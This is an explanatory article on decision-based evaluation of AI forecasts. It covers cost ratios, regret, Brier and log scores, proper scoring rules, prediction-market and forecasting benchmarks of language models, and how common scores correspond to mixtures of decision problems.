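# Scoring AI forecasts and judgments by the loss of the decisions they feed

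## What is a forecast scored against, and how does it become a decision?

Decision-based evaluation scores a forecast by the losses that result when people act on it. The more common method compares the forecast with what happened and summarizes the result as a general-purpose score, such as the percentage of correct answers. A system that does well by one method may not do well by the other. People now act on forecasts, answers and verdicts from artificial intelligence (AI) systems in medicine, law, farming and energy.

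An AI system produces a report, meaning any statement about something uncertain. A user reads the report and chooses an action. Once the outcome is known, the action and the outcome together determine the user's loss, called the decision loss. A conventional score uses only the report and the outcome. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) describe conventional scoring as verification at the "forecast level" and scoring by decision loss as verification at the "decision level".

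Reports take several forms. The fullest is a probability distribution over all possible outcomes. A wind-farm operator who must promise tomorrow's output needs to know how likely each wind speed is, and some machine-learning weather models now produce such distributions. For a yes-or-no event, a single probability is enough, as when a doctor uses a model's estimate of the chance of disease to decide whether to order a diagnostic test. A point estimate is one number with no statement of uncertainty. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) reports that power companies use computer forecasts of temperature in this form to predict demand, and that near certain critical temperatures a small improvement in the forecast can save them tens of thousands of dollars.

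An answer is a reply in words, such as a chatbot's explanation of why a program crashes. A verdict puts a case into a category. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) mentions preventive custody, where a court may rely on a model's sorting of defendants. For many verdicts, software computes a probability for each case and compares it with a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold is judging how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody has written that judgment down.

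### The protection problem

A farming example shows how costs and probabilities combine. A farmer has a crop worth 1 unit, and a frost tonight would destroy it. Covering the plants would save them and costs c, a number between 0 and 1. This c is the cost ratio, the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection prevents. If covers cost $2,000 and the crop is worth $10,000, then c = 0.2. Flores and colleagues credit this cost setup to a 1922 work by Ångström.

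Suppose the forecast gives frost a probability p. A farmer who protects the plants pays c whether or not there is frost. A farmer who does not protect them loses 1 if there is frost and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is p. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average exactly when p is greater than c. If c = 0.2, covering the plants is worthwhile at a 30% chance of frost but not at 10%. At 20%, the two actions cost the same on average.

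The best response to a report is the action with the lowest expected loss if the report is true. For a forecast F, a set of actions a and a loss L(a, y) when the outcome is y,

best response to F = the action a that minimises E[L(a, Y)], with Y drawn from F.

The best response to a forecast is the action with the smallest loss, averaged over the possible outcomes using the forecast's own probabilities. This rule also works with more than two actions. Raeth and Ludwig simulate a wind-power producer who can promise any of ten levels of output or switch the turbines off. Promising more brings in more money, but a producer who falls short has to buy expensive power elsewhere. The best response balances the extra income against the risk of a shortfall, and it depends on the whole distribution of wind speeds. Because the best response takes the forecast's probabilities as given, it can be a very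 bad action when the forecast is bad.

Even a farmer with perfect foresight has to pay c for covers on a freezing night. Regret excludes this loss, which no forecast could prevent. It is the farmer's loss minus the loss of a stated benchmark, which here is perfect foresight.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | loss c, regret 0 | loss c, regret c (false alarm) |
| Do not protect | loss 1, regret 1 − c (miss) | loss 0, regret 0 |

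A false alarm thus has a regret of c and a miss has a regret of 1 − c. With c = 0.2, these are 0.2 and 0.8, so one miss does as much harm as four false alarms. Subtracting the benchmark does not change the decision. The expected regret is (1 − p)c from protecting and p(1 − c) from not protecting, and the first is smaller exactly when p exceeds c, as before.

The same table gives the total regret over many decisions. If the owner of 100 such fields gets 15 false alarms and 2 misses, the total regret at c = 0.2 is 15 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6 crops, or 0.046 per field. Flores and colleagues prove that when a model's probabilities match observed frequencies, a threshold of c minimises this average. Two farmers with different covers or crops should therefore act at different probabilities of frost. A forecast of just "frost" or "no frost" has one threshold built in, so it cannot suit them both.

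In Raeth and Ludwig's more realistic version of the frost problem, damage sets in gradually over a band of three degrees, and they vary both the killing temperature and the relative costs of the two mistakes to represent many kinds of grower. They had to invent these cost functions because they searched for weather-dependent decisions already written out explicitly in this form and found none. They suggest that real cost functions may often be too commercially or politically sensitive to publish. This shortage of known costs is one practical reason why general scores are so common.

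### Four general measures

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that turn out to be right. To score a probability this way, an evaluator must first convert it to a verdict, often with a threshold of 0.5, after which a forecast of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers and appeared in more than half of the papers.

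The Brier score uses the forecast probability directly. For a yes-or-no event, it is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 for frost scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if frost comes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. The original formula, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), also adds the squared error on the opposite event, so its values are twice the modern ones. Brier gives an example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts score 0.19 on his scale (0.095 on the modern one). Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21).

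The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The forecast of 0.8 for frost scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if frost comes and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. Again, lower is better. The Brier and log scores differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0 and it happens, the Brier score for that forecast is 1, but the log score is infinite. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the standard training loss for language models is the log score, applied to the model's probabilities for the next piece of text.

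Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 0.2 probability of frost on 50 nights and frost comes on 10 of them, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. For full distributions, a 90% interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Brier's paper includes an early calibration check on 85 rain forecasts. The observed frequency of rain rose with the stated probability, but in the highest class, forecasts of 80% or more, rain fell only about half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust the scale.

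A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. In Brier's ten-day example it rained on three days, so a constant forecast of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but anyone relying on it would make the same decision every day. Brier wrote that besides calibration, one needs to know how often the forecasts fall near 0 or 1, where they are generally most useful. Meteorologists now call this second property sharpness.

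### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. Some natural-looking formulas give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. One is the distance between forecast and outcome, |p − x|, where lower is better. If a forecaster believes that the probability of frost is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 has an expected score of 0.3. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming certainty, which hides their doubt from the farmer.

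A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. Let q be the belief and p the report. Then

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 now has an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 1 still has 0.30, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. The log score is also strictly proper.

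Accuracy is only weakly proper. With a threshold of 0.5, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 can report anything from just over 0.5 up to 1 and expect the same score. The farmer's own loss, used as a score, is also only weakly proper. At c = 0.2, the farmer covers the plants whether the forecast is 0.3 or 0.9, so both forecasts lead to the same loss.

Properness is a fairly modest guarantee. It applies only to a forecaster who cares solely about the expected score, and it does not make the forecaster's belief well informed. An AI system also raises the question of what its belief is. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to a model, and call its reports honest when they match those beliefs.

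### Where the question came from

Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, opened his 1950 paper by observing that verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. One main complaint was that the forecasts with the best scores "may not be the most useful". Another was that forecasters responded to the scoring system instead of the weather, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier's score dealt with the second complaint. One section of the Bureau had already tried it for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. He attributed part of the early criticism to disillusionment, because the scores showed how seldom anyone could predict rain with confidence.

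The statistician Leonard Savage took up the first complaint in a 1971 paper on elicitation, which means getting people to state their probabilities. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on the paper's last section, quotes it at length. Savage began with a person who has something at stake and consults a weather forecaster, a doctor, a lawyer or a geologist. His rough rule for choosing between experts was a form of decision-based evaluation: employ the one whose past opinions, applied to one's own affairs, would have produced the largest average income.

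Savage called the rule "silly" when experience with the experts is meager, and said it is hard to apply when the consequences involve health or justice as well as cash. He imagined an official choosing a television weather forecaster for a city. Even with plenty of past forecasts, the official would still have no good way to choose, because so little was known about how the public used them. Savage also described a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to the event that then happens and to no other. This expert would be as useful as an omniscient one to a client who had learned to read the forecasts backwards, but ruinous to a client who took them at face value.

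The same paper connects honest scoring with profit and loss. Savage's example is an oil company that gives its geologist a small fraction of all profits and losses and bases every drilling decision on the geologist's probabilities. A geologist who knows this has no reason to misstate the probabilities. Savage pointed out that every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a share in some business, real or imaginary, and every such share produces a scoring rule that is at least weakly proper. He left open whether everything good or bad about a forecast comes down to profit and loss.

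The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *What is a good forecast?* (1993), separated three things that people mean by a good forecast: consistency, quality and value. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's actual judgment, and proper scoring rules exist to encourage it. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations, which the Brier score, the log score and calibration measure in different ways. Value is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts, and decision loss is a measure of it.

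Quality is much easier to measure from outside than consistency or value. When Brooks and Doswell checked 590 days of high-temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City, they could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments, and they could not quantify value because they had not studied the users. An evaluator with only a table of forecasts and outcomes has the same limits. Yet a high-quality forecast can have little value. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use to anyone. Murphy warned that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may not always rise with quality when a single measure is used to represent all its aspects.

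## Can the forecast with the better score lead to worse decisions?

Yes, as an example with two frost forecasters shows. Suppose cloudy and clear nights are equally common, and the probability of frost is 0.05 on cloudy nights and 0.2 on clear ones. Forecasters A and B report the correct 0.05 on cloudy nights. On clear nights, A reports 0.08, which is too low, and B reports 0.5, which is much too high. The farmer who uses the forecasts has a cost ratio of 0.1.

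| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on cloudy nights (true probability 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Report on clear nights (true probability 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.111 | 0.149 |
| Expected log score | 0.385 | 0.446 |
| Farmer's action on clear nights | does not protect | protects |
| Farmer's expected loss per night | 0.125 | 0.075 |

The Brier scores come from the formula (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is here the true probability. On clear nights, A scores 0.0144 + 0.16 = 0.1744 and B scores 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. On cloudy nights, both score 0.0475. A is also better calibrated, with an error of 0.12 on clear nights against B's 0.3. However, a farmer who follows A leaves the plants uncovered on clear nights and loses 0.2 of a crop on average, while a farmer who follows B spends the equivalent of 0.1 of a crop on covers. Over both kinds of night, the farmer who follows A loses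 two-thirds more than the one who follows B, who loses no more than a farmer who knew the true probabilities.

An error raises the farmer's expected loss only if it puts the report on the wrong side of c. The expected regret, measured against acting on the true probability, is then |q − c|, which is 0.1 on every clear night for A's reader. Because c lies between the report and the truth in these cases, the regret can never exceed the error, |p − q|. A forecast that is always within 0.01 of the true probability therefore adds at most 0.01 of a crop per night to the farmer's expected loss, whatever the threshold.

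A farmer whose covers cost more would do better with A instead. At c = 0.3, A's reader rightly leaves the plants uncovered on clear nights, while B's reader pays 0.3 to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. The expected losses are 0.125 with A and 0.175 with B. B is the better choice for cost ratios between 0.08 and 0.2, A is better between 0.2 and 0.5, and they are equally good outside those ranges. A has the better Brier score because that score in effect averages over many cost ratios.

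### Averaging two reports

Errors near a threshold can also prevent a change that is certain to improve the expected Brier score from improving decisions. If a model gives two different probabilities for the same event, their average has a better expected Brier score than one of them picked at random, by a quarter of the squared difference between them. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) examined whether averaging also improves decisions. It used 1,000 small artificial populations in which the counts fix the exact probability of each event, so the expected loss of every action could be computed without waiting for outcomes. A user could answer yes, answer no or defer. A wrong answer carried a loss of 1 and deferring carried a fixed loss. When the loss for deferring was 0.1, answering was worthwhile only if the probability of being right was at least 0.9.

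In one case, the true probability was 0.694. A commercial system called Jev reported 0.84 through one interface and 0.97 through another. The average of the two reports, 0.905, has a squared error of 0.045, which is smaller than the reports' average squared error of 0.049. But 0.905 is just over the threshold for answering yes, so the user answers yes and has an expected loss of 0.306. A user who picked one of the two reports at random would defer half the time and have an expected loss of 0.203.

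Across five deferral costs and the four model set-ups that Chen and Li tested, averaging increased the mean loss in only 3 of the 20 combinations. One of these increases was 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0012 to 0.0058). In all three combinations, the user would have done better to ignore the model and always defer. At a deferral cost of 0.1, averaging reduced the mean loss for three of the set-ups and made no difference for the fourth.

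### Frost, heat and wind

Raeth and Ludwig found larger differences in real weather forecasts. They compared the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on records of past weather. For each forecast, both systems produced an ensemble of 50 simulated futures, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. Using forecasts for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead, they worked out the best response to each ensemble in three tasks: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat and promising to deliver wind power. They then calculated the loss each action would have caused in the weather that followed.

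The two systems performed similarly on general measures. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a distribution as a forecast for every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores. For midnight temperatures, the machine-learning model had a slightly worse CRPS at 7 and 10 days and about the same at 15.

The frost costs differed much more. At 15 days, growers of hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, would have paid up to 15% less with the machine-learning model, while growers of crops that die in mild cold would have paid up to 11% more. The two systems also differed in decision calibration, which is how closely the cost a user expects from a forecast matches the actual cost. Depending on the task, the gap between expected and actual cost was from 19% smaller to 15% larger with the machine-learning model than with the other system.

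A simple cold bias could produce this pattern, because forecasts that run too cold suit growers who mainly fear frost. Raeth and Ludwig consider this unlikely, because they saw no systematic bias at 10 to 15 days and the differences remained when both mistakes cost the same. In the heat task, decisions based on the machine-learning model's forecasts cost up to 9% less at ten days for the highest danger temperatures, though the general scores were again similar.

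The systems differed little on the wind-power task. Raeth and Ludwig conjecture that this is because the producer's choices cover the whole range of output and an error costs about the same anywhere in it. The producer's loss then depends on the entire forecast distribution, much as CRPS does. A frost decision depends almost entirely on the forecast around one temperature, where two systems with the same overall score can differ a lot.

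Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions, and the "up to" percentages are the extremes among many hypothetical growers. They also checked each system against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which may account for part of the gap. The study is good evidence that the better system can depend on the task, but it can't show how often real growers would choose the wrong one.

### Betting on the forecasts

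Prediction markets let an evaluator use real prices instead of inventing costs. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens is worth buying exactly when the event's probability is higher than the contract's price. The price therefore acts as the cost ratio, and it varies by question.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, used this to score 23 language models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws its questions from the Kalshi market. Every model received the same news and market prices and gave a probability for each question. A fixed rule then staked $1 per question on yes or no, whichever had the higher ratio of forecast probability to price. A return of 1 means breaking even. The results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sports. Yang and colleagues highlight five models, with 95% intervals for two of the measures:

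| | Brier score (rank) | Calibration error (rank) | Average return (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 (1) | 0.042 (2) | 0.943 ± 0.042 (1) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 (2) | 0.043 (3) | 0.864 ± 0.052 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 (3) | 0.041 (1) | 0.909 ± 0.101 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 (4) | 0.067 (5) | 0.883 ± 0.053 (3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 (5) | 0.060 (4) | 0.805 ± 0.040 (5) |
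| Market prices | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |

Grok-4 was second by Brier score and fourth by return, but this may not be a real reversal like the one in the frost example, because the intervals for the three middle models overlap widely and their order on either measure could be chance. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout are clearly separated and rank in the same order on both measures. All five models lost money. They date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

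Detecting a small difference in Brier score takes a lot of data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market requires about 350 resolved questions, and an advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many. Neighbouring models in Prophet Arena's top four differ by only 0.003 to 0.005.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also object to profit as a measure of forecasting, because it mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. They cite *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which models trade with real money. By their summary, six leading models traded for 57 days and lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, but only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, a rival exchange. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also supports the objection. With the forecasts held fixed, better rules for choosing bets, sizing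 them and limiting risk materially improved the results, although the sample was modest.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) works out when accuracy turns into profit. Suppose the market price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and a forecaster reports 0.9. The forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but the forecaster still earns 0.1 per contract on average by buying at 0.5, because the forecast and the true probability are both above the price.

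A forecaster who scores better than the market can also lose money betting against it. In another of their examples, an event has three possible outcomes with true probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The market gives them 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, and the forecaster gives them 0.61, 0.39 and 0. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score. To the forecaster, the first outcome looks like the best bet, because its forecast is furthest above the market price. That contract costs 0.10 and pays 1 only 5% of the time, so the bet loses money on average.

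The remedy is to let the size of the bet depend on the size of the disagreement. For a yes-or-no event with price m, the forecaster buys 2(p − m) contracts, or sells if this is negative. With a true probability of q,

expected profit = 2(p − m)(q − m)
= [(m − q)² − (p − q)²] + (p − m)².

The square bracket is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score, and the last term is never negative. A forecaster who beats the market by Brier score therefore makes money on average, as long as the trades do not push the price too far. In the example with a price of 0.5, the bracket is −0.08 and the last term is 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.08, which comes entirely from disagreeing with the market in the right direction.

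Gu and colleagues prove a version of this result for every strictly proper scoring rule, with a different betting formula for each, and show that essentially no other betting rule has the same guarantee. A flat stake, such as Prophet Arena's $1, lacks this guarantee over a series of questions. One very good forecast can give a forecaster the better average Brier score, even if several small errors on the wrong side of the price lose more money than that forecast earns. When Gu and colleagues tested various betting rules on thousands of forecasts by AI models, only theirs reliably turned better accuracy into profit.

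### Forecasts of extreme outcomes

Some decisions depend on how large a quantity might become. A hospital planning for an epidemic needs to know how bad a bad season could be, and a score for a single yes-or-no question can miss errors in that estimate. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this in *Is Capability a Liability?* using simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which states grow and sometimes collapse. Language models forecast quantities such as a state's treasury by giving five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues then correlated the models' accuracy with their general capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

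Over short periods, more capable models tended to have better CRPS values, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across 28 models. Over the longest period they tended to have worse values, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Merrill and colleagues also converted the same distributions into probabilities of passing a single threshold and computed Brier scores. For the four quantities that often fell during the games, more capable models tended to do worse by CRPS over the longest period (correlation −0.50) but better by these Brier scores (+0.50).

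The problem was in the upper tail. More capable models detected growth and extended it further, which raised their 90th percentile but hardly moved their 10th. When growth stopped, the outcome fell far below the 90th percentile. A test on simulated data supports this explanation. The correlation was −0.62 for epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, but +0.61 for series that grew linearly and then dropped.

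The pattern also appeared in unlabelled real data. The correlations were −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for American house prices before the 2000s crash and −0.59 for consumer prices during hyperinflations, but Merrill and colleagues had picked these episodes knowing that the trend would break. Their fairest test used 1,339 measles seasons, both mild and severe, in American states from 1928 to 1962. The correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty weeks. It did not reverse for influenza, which grew less explosively.

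Telling the models what the numbers measured solved the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the study, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the pattern may not hold for current systems.

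CRPS is not a decision loss either, so the better model for a planner depends on the plan. A health department that only has to decide whether cases will pass a set level would do well to use a more capable model. With such a model, a department that buys enough supplies to cover the 90th percentile would overspend in most years. But Merrill and colleagues also found that the raised percentiles were closer to the truth in severe measles seasons. A department whose largest losses by far come from shortages in those seasons might still prefer the models with the worse CRPS.

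The choice of score affects training as well as evaluation. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real events with five proper scoring rules as the reward. The models trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score they were trained on, and the log-score model also had the lowest calibration error. The models differed less in overall accuracy than in calibration.

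### The price of a better forecast

A more accurate forecast can also leave its user worse off because it costs too much. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) gave language-model agents 1,251 planning problems based on real demand for electricity and hired bicycles. The agents chose how much capacity to provide under simulated contracts in which unused capacity and unmet demand both cost money. They could also pay for forecasts from specialised models.

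Always buying forecasts from one such model, Chronos-2, led to a lower decision loss (0.305) than a free method based on past demand at the same hour (0.317). When the overall score gave the price of forecasts the same weight as decision loss, always buying Chronos-2 scored 0.865 and the free method scored 0.515, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent in the test, bought cheap forecasts selectively. It matched the decision loss of the Chronos-2 policy for 2.6% of the price and scored 0.396 overall. The overall scores depend on the equal weighting and on Nagashima's prices, which reflect computing time, but GPT-6 Astra stayed ahead under two other weightings.

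Paid forecasts hindered some weaker agents. Gemma 4 12B, run without extended reasoning, produced a valid plan in 1,146 cases when it had only free methods and in 766 when it could also buy forecasts. Its overall score was worse with the paid forecasts even on the cases it completed under both conditions.

Forecasts with similar errors can also differ in how they are produced. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents on tasks where their forecast errors were within 10% of each other. On a scale of 100, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 17 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B for the soundness of its working steps but 11 points lower for efficiency. The decisions in CastWorld are about how to make a forecast, such as which data to look up, so the comparison does not measure the losses of people who use the forecasts.

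## What decisions do the common scores assume?

Accuracy assumes a user for whom a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. The Brier score assumes users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the log score gives extra weight to users whose ratios are near 0 or 1. These results rest on the fact that every decision problem produces a proper scoring rule and every proper scoring rule comes from some decision problem.

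### Turning a decision into a score

Take any decision with a loss L(a, y), and suppose the user always chooses the best response to the forecast F, written a(F). An evaluator can score the forecast by the loss that follows:

S(F, y) = L(a(F), y).

This score is proper whatever the decision is. Let Q be the forecaster's true belief. If the forecaster reports Q, the user takes the action with the smallest expected loss under Q. Any other report F leads the user to an action that is at best equally good. In symbols, with the outcome Y drawn from Q,

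E[S(Q, Y)] = min over a of E[L(a, Y)] ≤ E[L(a(F), Y)] = E[S(F, Y)].

*Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) credits the proof to a 2004 paper by Grünwald and Dawid and applies it to data releases. In one example, an adversary tries to locate a secret number by naming an interval of fixed length. The adversary's best choice is the interval they think most likely to contain the number. The resulting score is 0 if the number is in that interval and 1 if it is not.

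These scores are often not strictly proper. Two adversaries who name the same interval get the same score, however much their beliefs differ elsewhere. Some different beliefs also get the same score whenever the user has only a few actions, as with the farmer's loss. A score is strictly proper only if the decision is so finely graded that any wrong report leads to a worse action. For example, a user might set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1 and lose the squared distance between the setting and the outcome. The best response to a probability p is to set the dial to p, so the score is the Brier score.

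The dial also shows how to prove the converse. Given any proper score S, we can invent a decision in which the user names a probability distribution G and loses S(G, y). Because S is proper, a user who believes the forecast F can do no better than to name F, and then loses exactly S(F, y). Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, state this two-way match for scores and payoffs between 0 and 1. The converse is easy to prove because the invented decision need not be one that anyone ever faces. For yes-or-no events, a stronger theorem breaks every proper score down into protection problems like the farmer's.

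### Every proper score is a mixture of cost ratios

Suppose that many farmers with different cost ratios read the same forecast p, and that an evaluator gives a weight w(c) to the farmers with cost ratio c. Farmers with c below p protect their plants and the others do not. With regrets of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, measured against perfect foresight as before, the weighted totals are

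no frost: ∫ from 0 to p of c w(c) dc
frost: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc.

Each farmer's regret is a proper score, so the weighted total is also proper as long as no weight is negative. The less obvious half of the theorem is that every proper score has this form, apart from terms the forecaster cannot influence.

The proof is short for a smooth score. Write S₁(p) for the score if there is frost and S₀(p) for the score if there is not. A forecaster with belief q expects qS₁(p) + (1 − q)S₀(p), and properness requires this to be lowest at p = q. Its slope at that point must therefore be zero:

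q S₁′(q) + (1 − q) S₀′(q) = 0.

Therefore S₀′(q)/q equals −S₁′(q)/(1 − q), and w(q) denotes this common value. Then S₀′(c) = c w(c) and S₁′(c) = −(1 − c) w(c). Integrating these gives the two totals above, each plus the score of a perfect forecast.

The weight cannot be negative either. When a forecaster believes q and reports p, the slope of the expected score is w(p)(p − q). If w were negative around p, a forecaster whose belief q was slightly below p could get a better expected score by reporting p instead.

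Flores and colleagues trace the integral form to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. They write that Savage interpreted c as a rate of substitution in 1971, and that Schervish recognised in 1989 that the integral runs over decision problems with different cost ratios. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a version that does not require derivatives or continuity. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every cost ratio.

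The theorem also applies to decisions with more than two actions. Suppose a farmer can use no cover, a light cover that costs 0.05 and halves the damage, or a full cover that costs 0.3 and prevents all of it. The expected loss is p with no cover, 0.05 + 0.5p with the light cover and 0.3 with the full one. The light cover is best for forecasts between 0.1 and 0.5, and the full cover is best above 0.5.

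This farmer's regret always equals the average regret of two simple farmers, one with a cost ratio of 0.1 and one with 0.5. For example, a full cover on a frost-free night has a regret of 0.3, the average of the simple farmers' regrets of 0.1 and 0.5. No cover on a freezing night has a regret of 0.7, because a full cover would have reduced the loss from 1 to 0.3, and the simple farmers' regrets of 0.9 and 0.5 also average 0.7.

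### The Brier score and the log score

If every cost ratio from 0 to 1 has the same weight, w(c) = 1, the integrals are

no frost: ∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p²/2
frost: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

These average regrets are half the Brier score. For example, if the forecast is 0.8 and frost follows, the fifth of farmers with cost ratios above 0.8 fail to protect, and their average regret is 0.1. The other farmers protect and have no regret, so the average over all farmers is 0.02, while the Brier score is 0.04.

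Flores and colleagues leave out this factor of two when they state the theorem, but their proof in the appendix ends with twice the average regret. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) obtains the full Brier score by doubling the regrets to 2c and 2(1 − c). The factor doesn't affect rankings or percentage improvements. In an example from Flores and colleagues, an event happens 20% of the time, so always forecasting 0.2 has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A model that scores 0.1 removes 37.5% of the regret, averaged equally over cost ratios. The remaining average regret is 0.05, half the model's Brier score.

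The theorem also explains the Brier scores of forecasters A and B in the earlier frost example. On clear nights, acting on A's forecast instead of the true probability adds an expected loss of 0.0072, averaged over all cost ratios, and acting on B's adds 0.045. Each figure is half the forecaster's squared error.

The log score has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which cancels one factor in each integral:

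no frost: ∫ from 0 to p of dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − p)
frost: ∫ from p to 1 of dc/c = −ln p.

The log score involves no factor of two. Its weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the total weight is infinite. The log score is therefore a weighted sum of regrets rather than an average.

The log score gives cost ratios between 0.01 and 0.1 about three times as much total weight as those between 0.4 and 0.6, while the Brier score gives them less than half as much. An evaluator therefore has a reason to use the log score if they worry most about rare disasters with cheap precautions, and the Brier score if their users all face moderate trade-offs.

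The theorem is useful when an evaluator cannot see a model's probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that the regret at one threshold depends only on whether the forecast is above or below it. An evaluator can therefore pick a random threshold for each case, ask only whether the forecast is above it, and compute the regret. If the thresholds are evenly distributed, twice the average regret is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score, though a noisier one than the full probabilities would give.

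### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy puts all the weight on one cost ratio, c = 1/2. A false alarm and a miss then both have a regret of 1/2, so

accuracy = 1 − 2 × (average regret at c = 1/2).

The owner of 100 fields who had 15 false alarms and 2 misses received correct verdicts for 83% of the fields. If 10 of the fields had frost, a forecaster who always said "no frost" would have been right for 90% of them. But at the owner's actual cost ratio of 0.2, always saying "no frost" has an average regret of 0.08 per field, compared with 0.046 for the less accurate forecasts the owner received.

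Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer treatment, which can save a man's life but can also cause erectile dysfunction. Using accuracy to evaluate a screening model amounts to assuming that, for every patient, erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can miss harmful errors in their size. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing all of a cancer model's forecasts by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a patient whose risk is 40% hears that it is 4% and declines a biopsy.

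For a calibrated model, AUC does have an interpretation in terms of decisions, which the statistician David Hand published in 2009. If the event happens with frequency π,

AUC = 1 − (average regret) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the average takes its cost ratios from the model's own forecasts. If a model's forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so are the cost ratios. The average regret is then 1/12 and the AUC is 0.83. If another model's forecasts all lie below 0.1, its AUC reflects only users with cost ratios below 0.1.

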